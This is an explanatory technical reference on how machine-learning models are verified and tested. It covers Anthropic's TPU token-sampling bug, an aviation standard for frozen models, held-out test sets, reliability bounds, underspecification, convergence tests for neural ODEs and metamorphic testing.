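In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers noticed that the code that chooses Claude's next token sometimes discarded the most probable one when running on TPUs, Google's machine-learning chips. The models calculated probabilities in a 16-bit format called bf16, but the compiler, which translates code for the chip, had moved some operations to 32 bits for speed. The bf16 format keeps fewer than three decimal digits, so it stores 0.4000 and 0.4005 as the same number, about 0.4004, while a 32-bit format stores them as different numbers. Operations at different precisions could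 therefore rank different tokens first, and the code could drop the top token. The engineers added a workaround for the setting in which Claude always picks the most probable token.

In August 2025 Anthropic rewrote the code to remove the mismatch and took out the workaround, which had also been hiding a compiler bug. The bug affected approximate top-k, an operation the software used to find the most probable tokens quickly. The operation is supposed to make errors only among the least probable tokens, but for certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of inputs processed together), it sometimes returned completely wrong results. The fault also depended on which operations ran before or after it, and even on whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic switched to an exact version and moved some other operations to 32 bits.

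The engineers could establish that this was a bug without knowing what Claude should have said, because the top k numbers in a list have an exact definition. They also had a short program that reproduced the fault on TPUs but gave correct results on ordinary processors, which amounts to comparing two implementations.

Before a release, Anthropic relied on benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and trials with small groups of users. It says these evaluations were too noisy and missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. An average score can easily hide a fault like the routing error. If misrouting lowered accuracy by 10 percentage points on the 0.8% of requests it affected, overall accuracy would fall by 0.08 points. A test of 1,000 questions on which the model scores about 80% has a standard error of 1.3 points, which is too large to reveal that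 fall. Even in the worst hour, the fall would be only 1.6 points.

Some users could fare much worse than the average, because once a request had gone to the wrong server, the same user's later requests were likely to go there too. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in that period had at least one message misrouted. Others saw nothing wrong, so the complaints seemed to contradict each other. Privacy rules also limited which conversations the engineers could read. Anthropic has since developed evaluations designed to tell a working implementation from a broken one, and plans to run evaluations continuously on the systems that serve users.

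### The frozen model as a requirement

Aviation engineers are making the comparison of implementations a formal step. The European aviation standards body EUROCAE and the US-based engineering standards body SAE International are drafting a joint standard, ED-324/ARP6983. Under the draft, a team first trains a model, checks it against its requirements and freezes its parameters. Engineers then write the code for the aircraft's computer from a description of the frozen model, which puts into practice Kästner's idea of the model as a specification. According to *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* (2023), the draft's main objective for this stage is to preserve the trained model's behaviour on the final hardware.

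Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, show how to set the tolerance. Let f be the true answer for some input, f₁ the trained model's output and f₂ the output of the code on the aircraft. Then

|f − f₂| ≤ |f − f₁| + |f₁ − f₂|

In one example from Valot and colleagues, a network estimates a helicopter's weight. The designer allows a maximum error of 1.0, and the trained model's maximum error is 0.55, so by this measure the aircraft's code may differ from the trained model by up to about 0.45. The researchers calculated a margin like this for each of eight measures of accuracy and applied the smallest, 0.008. They then ran several implementations on 4,288 test inputs.

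| Number format | Computer | Largest difference from trained model | Within 0.008? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point | Server | 0.0000007 | Yes |
| 32-bit floating point | Embedded processor | 0.0000007 | Yes |
| 16-bit floating point (FP16) | Server | 0.003 | Yes |
| 16-bit floating point (bf16) | Server | 0.02 | No |
| 16-bit integers | Server | 0.0004 | Yes |
| 12-bit integers | Server | 0.02 | No |

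This comparison doesn't require a helicopter's measured weight, so engineers could run it on inputs for which they have no measurements. Valot and colleagues used the test inputs for simplicity, and a larger difference could occur on other inputs. They suggest that later work might prove a limit on the difference.

The description can also be incomplete. Valot and colleagues used ONNX, a common format for exchanging networks, and found that some of its definitions lack critical details. ONNX also doesn't specify what happens when a result is too large for the number format, such as 127 + 1 in signed 8-bit integers. Two careful teams could then write different programs, as they could with the rule for moving households.

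The standard is still a draft. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* reported about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and a target publication date of June 2026. The working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, now gives 31 December 2026. The first edition will cover only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service, and will exclude the functions whose failure would be most dangerous. Bezzecchi and colleagues report the US Federal Aviation Administration's concern that the draft emphasizes the development process over evaluation of the finished product.

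Freezing a model preserves any mistakes made in training. If the training program skipped the intercept, y = 2.27x becomes the requirement, and code that computed the correct 2x + 1 would fail the comparison. Correct training code would prevent that mistake but can still produce a model that is wrong about the world. The networks that learned to tell adults from children instead of detecting Covid-19 could have come from a program with correct gradients, run on flawless hardware. The training equations contain nothing about lungs or viruses, so what a network learns about them depends on the scans.

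## What data can and cannot specify

Developers usually find out what a network has learned about lungs by trying it on scans they kept out of training, called the held-out test set. Each scan comes with an answer that the developers accept as correct, and the share the network gets right estimates how often it will be right in future. This is the most common substitute for verification. It resembles comparing a program's output with an exact solution, most closely when the test set defines what the model is supposed to do, as a specification would.

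### Treating the test set as a requirement

*Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae, 2019) proposes using test data as the requirements specification. Developers normally collect one body of data and split it into training and test sets, so nobody decides what the test set should contain. Under the proposal, the developers and their client first agree on the conditions the model will meet and how well it must perform in each, then collect test data to match.

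The training data become the design specification because engineers can choose the examples a network learns from but can't set its parameters by hand. They can also record the training settings and random seeds so that others can repeat the training.

The example in the paper is a detector for an automated car that must tell pedestrians from vehicles.

| Conditions | Share of test data | Pedestrians identified correctly | Vehicles identified correctly |
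|---|---|---|---|
| Fine day | 40% | 90% | 80% |
| Fine night | 30% | 85% | 85% |
| Rainy day | 20% | 90% | 80% |
| Rainy night | 10% | 85% | 85% |

The table is an improvement on a single score. If pedestrians are spread across the conditions in the same proportions as in the data, a detector that just meets the table identifies 88% of them overall. A detector that identifies 95% of pedestrians in the first three conditions and 25% on rainy nights also identifies 88% overall, but it does not meet the table.

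The specification here is the table, which people wrote. The pictures only test whether a detector meets it. The table sets allowed error rates, but it doesn't specify the correct answer for each picture. It allows a detector to mistake one pedestrian in ten for a vehicle on a fine day, so a detector that made this mistake with everyone in a wheelchair could still pass.

Someone also has to list the conditions to test. Kuwajima and colleagues cite a catalogue of 1,469 things that can go wrong in computer vision. Testing each one is feasible, but they form more than a million pairs, and some may cause trouble only in combination, such as rain at night. The researchers acknowledge that developers lack a method for defining when test data are complete.

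### Finitely many answers, some of them wrong

A test set gives the right output for a finite number of inputs. The rule y = 2x + 1 gives 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11 when x is 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The following rule gives the same five answers, because the added product is zero at each of those points:

y = 2x + 1 + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)(x − 4)(x − 5)

At x = 6, the straight line gives 13 and the other rule gives 133. They also differ between the data points, giving 6 and about 4.6 at x = 2.5. Testing at x = 6 would eliminate the other rule, but multiplying its product by (x − 6) creates a new one that also fits the result at x = 6.

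The labels in a test set can also be wrong. If 1% of them are, a perfect model scores 99%, and a model can score 100% only by reproducing the mistakes. Kuwajima and colleagues suggest finding some of these mistakes by checking which part of the picture the network relied on. If that part was sensible but the answer was "wrong", the label may be inaccurate. The developers then correct the label and leave the network alone, so they are judging both by their own reading of the picture.

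A random split is also a problem because the test data come from the same collection process as the training data and have the same gaps. If the developers of the Covid-19 networks had set aside a random tenth of their data, that tenth would have contained the same mix of sick adults and healthy children, and a network that could only tell adults from children would have scored well. Kuwajima and colleagues point out more generally that developers know their training and test data are alike but don't know how either relates to the data the model will receive in use.

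### How much a clean test record supports

*Reliability in Machine Learning*, by Grote, Genin and Sullivan, sets out conditions under which held-out testing provides a guarantee. If the test cases are a random sample from some probability distribution, a model's score on them is an unbiased estimate of its accuracy, defined as its chance of being right on a new case from that distribution. With a large sample, the score is unlikely to be far from the model's accuracy.

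The guarantee fails if the developers used the test set to choose the model. If 1,000 programs each answer 100 yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, the best of them will typically score about 66% by luck. A developer who picks that program and reports its score overstates its accuracy, which is still 50%. Grote and colleagues therefore say that developers can use a test set only once. They also say that each example held back for testing makes the estimate more precise but leaves one fewer to learn from.

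For safety, the important number is often the failure rate. Let p be the chance that a model fails on any one case. If the cases are independent, the chance of passing n of them without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For small p, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, and the logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so p is about 3/n. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the developers can claim a failure rate below 0.1%, because a model with a 0.1% failure rate would have only about a 5% chance of passing all 3,000 tests. One failure among the 3,000 raises the bound to about 0.16%.

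The number of tests needed grows in proportion to the reliability required. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a requirement that civil airliners have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation, a figure that excludes software faults. To support that rate for a piece of software by testing alone, it would have to run for about 3 billion hours, or 342,000 years, without failure. Running 1,000 copies at once would reduce the time to 342 years.

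*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) makes the general argument with a stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a 10-hour mission. A system that just met this target would fail on average once in 10 billion hours, so testers running 10,000 copies at once should expect to wait 114 years for the first failure. Butler and Finelli add that someone must also decide whether each output is correct, which often takes longer than producing it. For a pedestrian detector, someone would have to label every picture.

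Their subject was ordinary software, so this arithmetic applies to more than learned models. But the developers of a flow solver can also use theory, which predicts how fast the solver's error should shrink as the grid is refined. Roy and colleagues needed only five grids to expose mistakes in two working codes. Without such a prediction, developers have to wait for failures, and some are very rare. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

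Test evidence also has to be gathered again after a repair. Littlewood and Strigini point out that fixing one fault can introduce another, and that the only apparent way to gain confidence in the fix is to run the program for a long time without a failure. Retraining a network can change its answer to any input, including those it got right before, so the 3,000 tests the old model passed don't count towards the new one.

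### When future cases differ from the test cases

All these figures assume that future cases come from the same distribution as the test cases. Littlewood and Strigini say that a program's reliability depends on the environment it runs in, and give the example of operating systems, which are much more reliable at some sites than at others. In 1993, they knew of no way to predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another.

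The detector that fails on rainy nights shows how large the effect can be. It identifies 88% of pedestrians when a tenth of them appear on rainy nights, but only 74% in a city where three tenths do, although neither the detector nor the difficulty of any picture has changed. Developers can calculate the new figure only if they have measured the detector's accuracy in each condition. They can't calculate it if the cities differ in a way they didn't think to record.

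Distributions change for many reasons. Grote and colleagues note that as the Covid-19 virus mutated, many of its early symptoms lost their predictive value. Using a model can also change the cases it is applied to, as when an epidemic forecast leads a government to alter its lockdown policy. Kuwajima and colleagues recommend comparing operational data with the test data, so that developers at least notice when the two diverge.

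Sometimes nobody can collect test data from the conditions that matter. Jakeman and colleagues distinguish the conditions in which scientists validate a model from those in which they use it. For the Humboldt Glacier, scientists can validate a model on changes over the last decade, but they need it to forecast how much ice the glacier will lose by 2100. Jakeman and colleagues note that supporting data become scarcer as the task gets closer to the intended use.

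### Equal scores, different models

A high test score is less reassuring when different kinds of models can achieve it, and D'Amour and colleagues (2020) show in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that they often can. They call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Developers tend to treat these models as interchangeable, although they may behave very differently outside that distribution.

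One of their illustrations is the SIR model of an epidemic, which divides a population into susceptible, infected and recovered people. It has two parameters: β, the rate at which an infected person infects others while nearly everyone is susceptible, and D, the average length of an infection. Early on, the number of infected people grows at a rate of about β − 1/D per day, so early case counts reveal this difference but not the two parameters separately. Take a city of a million people with one initial case:

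| | Long infection | Short infection |
|---|---|---|
| β, per day | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| D, in days | 10 | 2 |
| Early growth rate, per day | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Infected on day 20 | 55 | 55 |
| Infected at the peak | 300,000 | 45,000 |

Someone who fitted the model to the first 15 days and tested it on the next five could not choose between the columns. More counts from the same early period would hardly help, because the two predictions for day 20 differ by less than 0.1%. A study of how long people stay infected would distinguish them, but that is a different kind of information. Underspecification can arise wherever people fit parameters to data, even in models that have governing equations, such as the SIR model.

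D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a neural network widely used to classify images, on the ImageNet collection of photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed. Their accuracy on held-out photographs was 75.9%, give or take about 0.1 percentage points. On pixelated photographs, the spread in accuracy rose to 2.4 points. Accuracy on the held-out photographs did not predict which copies would do badly on the pixelated ones.

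In medicine, too, models for analyzing photographs of the retina did about equally well on held-out images, but their performance diverged on images from a type of camera missing from the training data. A hospital using such a camera would be relying on a property that the developers had left to the random seed. D'Amour and colleagues also report examples from language processing, genomics and the prediction of patients' risks from health records.

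Two models with the same average score can disagree on many inputs, even within the original distribution. If two classifiers each label 75.9% of photographs correctly and never err on the same photograph, they disagree on 48.2% of the photographs, the sum of their 24.1% error rates.

Developers can look for possible errors without labelling new data by training several copies of a model with different seeds, running them on pictures from a new camera, and seeing where their answers differ. Disagreement is a warning, but agreement is weaker evidence that the answers are correct, because all the copies can make the same mistake.

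### Eight climate models trained on the same record

The copies of ResNet-50 diverged on a task that most users would consider artificial. *AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) compares eight learned models of the global atmosphere, submitted by six groups, under unfamiliar conditions that are close to the models' purpose. The learned parts of each model had to be trained only on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, for 1979 to 2014. The years 2015 to 2024 were for testing.

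Each model received the historical sea-surface temperatures and sea ice and simulated the atmosphere above them, in five runs with small variations. The organizers did not allow carbon dioxide as an input, because of earlier trouble with overfitting. Carbon dioxide rose steadily throughout the training period, so a model can infer the date from it and learn when events happened, such as a major El Niño (a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific). On the historical record, a model that has learned the effect of carbon dioxide can be hard to distinguish from one that has memorized when events happened.

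For comparison, the study includes GFDL-CM4, a conventional climate model built on physical equations. Most of the learned models had smaller average errors against ERA5 than GFDL-CM4 did, and most reproduced the atmosphere's response to El Niño slightly better. This comparison favours the learned models, because they were trained on ERA5 and GFDL-CM4 was not tuned to match it. The available GFDL-CM4 runs also end in 2014, so they can't show how it would have done in the test decade.

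The organizers then raised the sea-surface temperature everywhere by 2 °C in one experiment and by 4 °C in another. According to Henn and colleagues, the models' responses differed far more than in the historical runs. The table compares seven of the eight models. It leaves out NeuralGCM, which shares its underlying simulation with NeuralGCM-HRD.

| Learned model | Warming in 2015–2024 | Response over land to warmer seas |
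|---|---|---|
| NeuralGCM-HRD, DLESyM | Captured better | Extra warming, much as in GFDL-CM4 |
| ArchesWeather, ArchesWeatherGen | Captured better | Warming, but no more than over the sea |
| ACE2.1-ERA5, cBottle-1.3, MD-1.5 | Captured worse | Cooling |

The three models that cooled over land also did worst on the warming of the test decade. Checking the trend in the held-out data as well as the average error would therefore have given some warning. But that check would not have caught every problem, because ArchesWeather and ArchesWeatherGen captured the recent warming better and still missed the extra warming over land. DLESyM had an advantage in the test decade because its training data ran until June 2016.

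AIMIP is weaker evidence about causes than the ResNet-50 experiment, because its models differ in design and in how they handle missing data, as well as in their random starting points. Sea-surface temperature has no value over land, and some groups filled the gap with a constant that stayed the same when the sea warmed. This choice does not fully explain why some models cooled over land, since ArchesWeather used a constant and did not cool, while ACE2.1-ERA5 cooled without one. Henn and colleagues conclude that the models' architecture and their sensitivity to large-scale changes in the inputs must also matter.

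ERA5 doesn't provide an exact answer for the past either, because observations poorly constrain its rainfall and some of its trends. GFDL-CM4 doesn't fully reproduce ERA5's rainfall trend in the tropical Pacific, but Henn and colleagues say this may not be an error in GFDL-CM4, because ERA5 departs from observational records there. A learned model that matched ERA5 perfectly would also depart from those records.

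### Why data alone do not single out the intended function

The curve through five points proves that a finite set of examples never determines a function. By itself, this proof has little bearing on practice, because few training programs would produce a rule that jumps from 11 to 133. Training programs are biased towards some functions over others, and a defender of held-out testing could hope that the data and this bias together leave only one candidate, or several that behave alike.

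The 50 copies of ResNet-50 refute that hope for one standard procedure. In Kuwajima and colleagues' terms, they all had the same design specification apart from the seed, and they met the same requirements specification almost equally well. If two copies give different answers to a pixelated photograph of a dog, at least one of them is wrong, and nothing in the training data or the held-out score determined which. Fixing the seed would make the result repeatable, but the choice among the 50 would still be arbitrary. This one counterexample is enough to show that the specification was incomplete. Whether another procedure has the same defect has to be tested, but the examples from medicine, genomics and language suggest that it often will.

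Developers can respond by adding photographs from the new camera to the training and test sets, which would probably remove much of the models' disagreement about that camera. More photographs from the old cameras might lower the average error but would not necessarily make the models agree on the new one. Someone therefore has to decide that differences between cameras matter, just as someone had to decide which changes to a picture should leave a classifier's answer unchanged. That decision adds to the specification, and it comes from knowledge of hospitals, not from the existing photographs.

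No observations exist of an ocean 4 °C warmer. Henn and colleagues say these runs have no definitive right answer, and they judge the results against physically based models. They could call cooling over land implausible because climate scientists already expected land to warm more than the sea. Such an expectation can serve as a test even without observations.

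## Convergence tests when no equation is known

Numerical analysts can predict how fast a flow solver's error should fall as the grid gets finer. To test a learned model in the same way, a checker needs something to refine and a prediction of how fast the error should fall as it is refined.

### Why most networks have no expected rate

Jakeman and colleagues give three reasons why code verification by convergence is difficult for learned models, one of which is that most neural networks have no known convergence rate, except for certain classes of functions. For example, a Taylor expansion gives the order of accuracy of a numerical scheme for the heat equation, but no equivalent calculation is known for a pedestrian detector.

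There is also no general procedure for refining a network that is equivalent to making a grid's cells smaller. A developer can make a network wider or deeper, but no general rule specifies by how much as the data increase.

Finally, the error often stops falling because the optimizer has stopped making progress, for example at a set of parameters that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. In the spring program, an error that levelled off at 0.052 revealed a typo, but in a network the same pattern could also come from a correct program whose training got stuck.

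Jakeman and colleagues recommend running convergence tests anyway and reporting the results. They advise developers to start with simple problems that have known answers, such as recovering a known model from artificial data, and to measure how the error changes as the amount of data and the model's complexity increase. They also recommend repeating the training on different samples of data to see how much of the error depends on the sample.

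For solution verification, developers should repeat these tests on realistic benchmarks, such as MISMIP, a set of standard problems for ice-sheet models. If retraining at many sizes takes too much computation, Jakeman and colleagues advise measuring the error at the size the developers intend to use. Developers then know the error for that model, but not how much a larger model or more data would reduce it.

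Some learned models have usable theory. Jakeman and colleagues list polynomial chaos expansions, which approximate a simulation's output by a sum of polynomials in its uncertain inputs, and Gaussian processes, which estimate an unknown output from known outputs at similar inputs. They also list operator methods, which learn to turn one function into another, for example a map of ice thickness into a map of velocity. The theory for operator methods is less settled, and the study they cite for it was in preparation.

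### Training at one step and running at others

Some networks have a time step that a checker can refine. In a neural ordinary differential equation, or neural ODE, a network predicts how fast a system is changing, and a conventional numerical method, such as Euler's, uses these rates to calculate the next state. Developers train the network on observations taken at one interval but can run it with other time steps afterwards.

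Krishnapriyan, Queiruga and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Continuous Models for Continuous Physics*, use this freedom to test whether a network has learned a continuous motion or only how to jump from one observation to the next. Their test has four steps:

1. Train the network on observations a time Δt apart, using a numerical method with step Δt.
2. Run the model with the same step along a held-out trajectory, and measure its average distance from the observations. This is the usual held-out test.
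3. Run it again with larger and smaller steps. For Δt = 0.1, Krishnapriyan and colleagues suggest steps from 0.001 to 10, adjusted slightly so that the computed times line up with the observations.
4. Pass the model if its error at every step smaller than Δt is at most 1 + ε times its error at Δt, where ε is a tolerance that the developers choose.

They recommend repeating the test from several starting points. If the model fails, the developers retrain it with a higher-order method and test it again.

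The test needs observations but no governing equation. It is weaker than an order-of-accuracy test because the error doesn't have to fall at a particular rate or approach zero. Krishnapriyan and colleagues allow the error to level off because a fitted model always has some error from its training.

### The spring, learned from data

Their first example is the spring from the start of this reference, with dx/dt = y and dy/dt = −x. The network is so simple, with only four parameters, that its best fit can be calculated by hand. In 0.1 units of time, the point (x, y) turns through 0.1 radians, so exact observations follow the rule

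x_new = 0.995004x + 0.099833y

y_new = −0.099833x + 0.995004y

where the two numbers are cos 0.1 and sin 0.1. Let the learned equation for x be dx/dt = ax + by. An Euler step of 0.1 gives

x_new = x + 0.1·(ax + by)

This matches the observations if a = (0.995004 − 1)/0.1 = −0.04996 and b = 0.099833/0.1 = 0.99833. The equation for y works the same way, so a perfectly trained network learns

dx/dt = −0.04996x + 0.99833y

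dy/dt = −0.99833x − 0.04996y

The true equations have 0 in place of 0.04996 and 1 in place of 0.99833. The extra terms act like friction and shrink the point's distance from the origin by about 5% per unit of time. By t = 10, the exact solution of the learned equations is 0.607 from the origin instead of 1.

The table compares Euler's method applied to the true equations with Euler's method applied to the learned ones. Both runs start at (1, 0), and each error is the distance from the true state at t = 10.

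| Step h | Error, true equations | Error, learned equations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.646 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.284 | 0.221 |
| 0.025 | 0.133 | 0.313 |
| 0.0125 | 0.064 | 0.354 |
| 0.01 | 0.051 | 0.362 |
| 0.00625 | 0.032 | 0.374 |
| Limit as h shrinks | 0 | 0.393 |

The learned model fails the test because its error rises as the step shrinks. A held-out test at step 0.1 could not reveal this, because the model's error at that step is zero from any starting point. Training would even replace the true equations with the damped ones, because solving the true equations with Euler's method does not reproduce the observations.

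A higher-order method distorts the equations much less. The explicit midpoint method, which is second order, uses the rate of change halfway through each step. A perfect fit with this method has a limiting error of about 0.017 at t = 10. With fourth-order Runge-Kutta (RK4), which combines four estimates of the rate in each step, the limiting error is about 0.000008.

Strictly, the perfect RK4 fit fails too, because 0.000008 is more than zero. Real training leaves a larger error at the original step, which hides the difference. In a theoretical example by Krishnapriyan and colleagues, a parameter error of 0.00001 is enough to keep the test from detecting the RK4 model's fault. Whether a model passes therefore depends partly on how imperfect its training was.

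A failure can also be less serious than it sounds. If the observations are 0.01 apart, a perfect Euler fit has a limiting error of 0.049, about the same as the 0.051 error that Euler's method makes with the true equations at that step size. An error of this size might be acceptable for some purposes.

### Results on other systems

Krishnapriyan and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained networks on the spring and four other systems. Two were pendulums, one described by its angle and the other by its horizontal and vertical position. The others were the Lotka-Volterra equations, which describe predator and prey populations, and a double gyre, a flow with two neighbouring vortices. In all five main experiments, the Euler network's error was low at the training step and high at smaller steps, while the RK4 network's error fell and levelled off.

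For the double gyre, they trained the networks on snapshots of the flow 0.5 units of time apart. At steps of 0.25 and 0.8, the Euler network produced grainy pictures that did not match the flow, but the RK4 network's matched it closely. In another experiment, they trained networks on a pendulum and ran them from new starting angles at a step 100 times smaller. The RK4 network followed the true paths, but the Euler network soon left them. The RK4 network also passed when the pendulum's observations came at irregular times, with some missing.

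RK4 did not always pass. The table shows how the result for the spring depended on the time between observations.

| Time between observations | Euler | Midpoint | RK4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| 0.2 | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| 0.5 | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Methods other than neural networks can have the same fault. SINDy, which searches for a short formula to describe a system, usually estimates rates of change from the differences between successive observations. On the spring and the pendulum, it failed the convergence test with a first-order estimate of those rates but passed with a fourth-order estimate.

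These experiments are good evidence that a network can fit its observations and still get the motion between them wrong. They are weaker evidence about how the test performs on real measurements, because Krishnapriyan and colleagues generated all the data from known equations. They also left out chaotic systems, divergent systems, and extremely stiff systems, which can force simple numerical methods to take very small steps. In a chaotic system, small differences grow so quickly that two sound runs with different step sizes soon give different results. The atmosphere is chaotic, so the test does not directly apply to long forecasts from learned weather models.

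### The equation a program solves exactly

In the spring example, the error was the difference between the program's answer and the right one. Backward error analysis instead identifies the problem that the program's answer solves exactly. *Rod Flow* (2026), a paper on how networks train, traces the term largely to James Wilkinson's work on linear algebra in the 1960s. *Backward Error Analysis for Perturbation Methods* (2016) sums up the idea as "a good numerical method gives the exact solution to a nearby problem".

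Euler's method with a step of 0.1 does not solve dx/dt = y exactly. At each step, though, its output lies exactly on the solution of a slightly different pair of equations:

dx/dt = 0.0498x + 0.9967y

dy/dt = −0.9967x + 0.0498y

This spring gains energy, so the Euler program in the first table of this reference ended up too far from the origin. To fit exact observations, the network has to cancel that growth, so it learns friction of almost the same size.

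Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *On Numerical Integration in Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, worked out this effect for neural ODEs in general. Let f be the true rate of change and f′ its table of derivatives. A network trained with Euler steps of size h approaches

f + (h/2)·f′f + smaller terms

For the spring, f turns (x, y) into (y, −x), and applying it again gives f′f = (−x, −y). With h = 0.1, the correction is −0.05x in the first equation and −0.05y in the second, which is the friction calculated above. Zhu and colleagues prove that, for a method of order p, the gap between the learned and true rates is at most a constant times h^p plus a term for imperfect training. The proof assumes small steps and smooth, bounded functions.

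This result gives a learned model an order of accuracy. Developers don't need more frequent observations to test it, because they can train the network with several smaller steps between one observation and the next. When Zhu and colleagues refined the training step for a pendulum, they measured an order of 1.01 for Euler's method and 1.97 for the midpoint method, close to the expected 1 and 2. The spring shows how this works, with observations 0.1 apart and perfect training:

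| Training step | Steps between observations | Limiting error at t = 10 | Observed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.393 | |
| 0.05 | 2 | 0.221 | 0.83 |
| 0.025 | 4 | 0.118 | 0.91 |
| 0.0125 | 8 | 0.061 | 0.96 |

The limiting error is the error that remains when developers run the finished model with very small steps. They can estimate it from held-out observations without knowing the true equation. If the order of convergence settled at the wrong value, they would have reason to look for a mistake in the numerical method's code. With real data, noise and imperfect training would eventually stop the error from falling, so developers would need to train with several step sizes large enough that the numerical method causes most of the error.

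Backward error analysis also describes an error in terms that a modeller can judge. Fillion and Corless (2014), in *On the epistemological analysis of modeling and computational error*, propose measures of computational error that can be interpreted as modelling error. An engineer may not know whether an error of 0.393 at t = 10 matters, but can compare friction of 5% per unit of time with the friction in a real spring. In a 2023 lecture, Fillion says that whether an answer is accurate enough is a harder question than which of two answers is closer to the truth, and depends on the context.

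Nobody can identify friction by inspecting the thousands of parameters in a larger network, but the theory can still predict some faults. Zhu and colleagues prove that a neural ODE cannot exactly learn the structure of a frictionless mechanical system unless its numerical method is symplectic, meaning the method preserves that structure. Euler's method and RK4 are not symplectic. The RK4 fit to the spring gains energy, but so slowly that its distance from the origin takes about ten million time units to double.

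### What a pass establishes

Krishnapriyan and colleagues say that passing the convergence test shows that a model has learned some continuous dynamics, but not necessarily the true ones. For example, a network that had learned the mistyped spring equation, with 1.01 in place of 1, could pass because its error would fall and then level off.

Observations can also be compatible with more than one continuous motion. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, one quantity rises steadily while another swings through exactly one full cycle between observations. The second quantity has the same value at every observation, so the data show neither that it moves nor where it is in its cycle. Zhu and colleagues exclude such cases from their proof by assuming that the true system has no rapid oscillations of this kind. Justifying that assumption for a real system requires knowledge of the system or more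 frequent observations.

The convergence test doesn't apply to most learned models because they have no time step. Examples include image classifiers and networks that predict tomorrow's weather directly from today's without calculating rates of change.

### Whether error should fall at a known rate as data grow

Developers of these other models can still vary the amount of training data or the size of the network and measure how the error changes. If the error follows a regular curve, they might use that curve as the expected rate.

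Theory sometimes gives the rate at which error should fall as data increases. When someone estimates an average from n random samples, the typical error is proportional to 1/√n, so four times as much data halves it. Jakeman and colleagues call this a Monte Carlo-type rate and suggest looking for it while increasing the data for a large network of fixed size. They say this check can help developers decide whether to improve the model. If the error is still falling at this rate, a shortage of examples probably explains much of the remaining error.

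The rate is most useful with artificial data from a known model. Suppose a checker adds random noise to points on the line y = 2x + 1. If the program is correct, the typical error in the slope should halve each time the number of points quadruples. The program that skips the intercept converges to a slope of about 2.27, so its error stays near 0.27 however many points the checker uses.

On a real task, developers rarely know the rate in advance. Suppose a correct program's error would halve with every fourfold increase in data, but a fault adds half a percentage point:

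| Training examples | Error, correct program | Error, faulty program |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8.0% | 8.5% |
| 4,000 | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| 16,000 | 2.0% | 2.5% |
| 64,000 | 1.0% | 1.5% |

Someone who knew the error should halve would be suspicious, because the faulty program's error falls by factors of only 1.9, 1.8 and 1.7. Developers who had only the last column could reasonably conclude that the task was harder than they thought. Even if the error levelled off completely, the cause might be wrong labels or a network that was too small, rather than a fault in the program.

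A measured curve can still reveal changes. If the error had fallen from 8% to 4% to 2% and the next run also gave 2%, the developers could check for a damaged batch of data or a recent change to the training code. They could not detect a fault that was present in every run, because it would already have affected the curve. Changing the size of the network has the same limitation, and developers can enlarge it in many ways, each of which might produce a different curve.

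## Testing known properties when the right answer is unknown

Developers who have neither a correct answer nor an expected rate of convergence may still know some properties the answers should have, for instance that rotating an object must not change its weight.

In a 1982 paper, the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker described what she called non-testable programs. Testers normally rely on a test oracle, which is any way of telling whether an output is correct. Some programs have no oracle because people wrote them to find an answer that nobody knew. Others produce too much output for anyone to check. Weyuker was writing about ordinary software, but learned weather models have both problems. One forecast from Huawei's Pangu-Weather model contains about 72 million numbers. Meteorologists can compare it with observations a few days later, but they have no observations of an ocean 4 °C warmer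 than today's to compare a forecast with.

### Comparing two answers

Metamorphic testing, a method from the late 1990s, checks the relation between two outputs instead of comparing one output with a known right answer. The tester runs the program, changes the input in a way that should have a known effect on the output, and runs the program again. The known effect is called the metamorphic relation.

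Take a network f that estimates a molecule's energy from the positions x of its atoms. The energy depends on how the atoms are arranged but not on which way the molecule faces. For any rotation T, therefore,

f(Tx) = f(x)

Suppose the molecule has two atoms and its true energy is (d − 1)², where d is the distance between them. The developers happen to train the network on molecules that all lie along the horizontal axis, and it learns (|x₂ − x₁| − 1)², which uses only the horizontal distance. The two formulas agree on all the training data and on any test set drawn from the same source. A rotation separates them. With the first atom at (0, 0), the network gives:

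| | Second atom | Network's energy |
|---|---|---|
| Original molecule | (1.2, 0) | 0.04 |
| Same molecule turned by 90° | (0, 1.2) | 1 |

The two energies should be equal but they differ, so at least one is wrong. The tester can conclude this without knowing the formula for the energy, but can't tell from the test which one is wrong.

Some outputs should change with the input. The force on an atom has a direction, so it must turn with the molecule, and the relation becomes f(Tx) = T f(x). In either case, the tester allows for rounding errors and tries many molecules and angles. The test can still miss a fault that appears only at an untried angle, and ruling that out requires a proof. Developers can also give the network only the distances between atoms, so rotation can't affect its answer. The test then checks whether they coded that design correctly.

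### Properties that wrong models share

Testers can draw on several kinds of property, but a badly wrong model can have most of them.

| Property | Example | A wrong model that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | Turning a molecule leaves its energy unchanged | One that always outputs zero |
| Conservation | The total mass of air stays the same | One that forecasts no change in anything |
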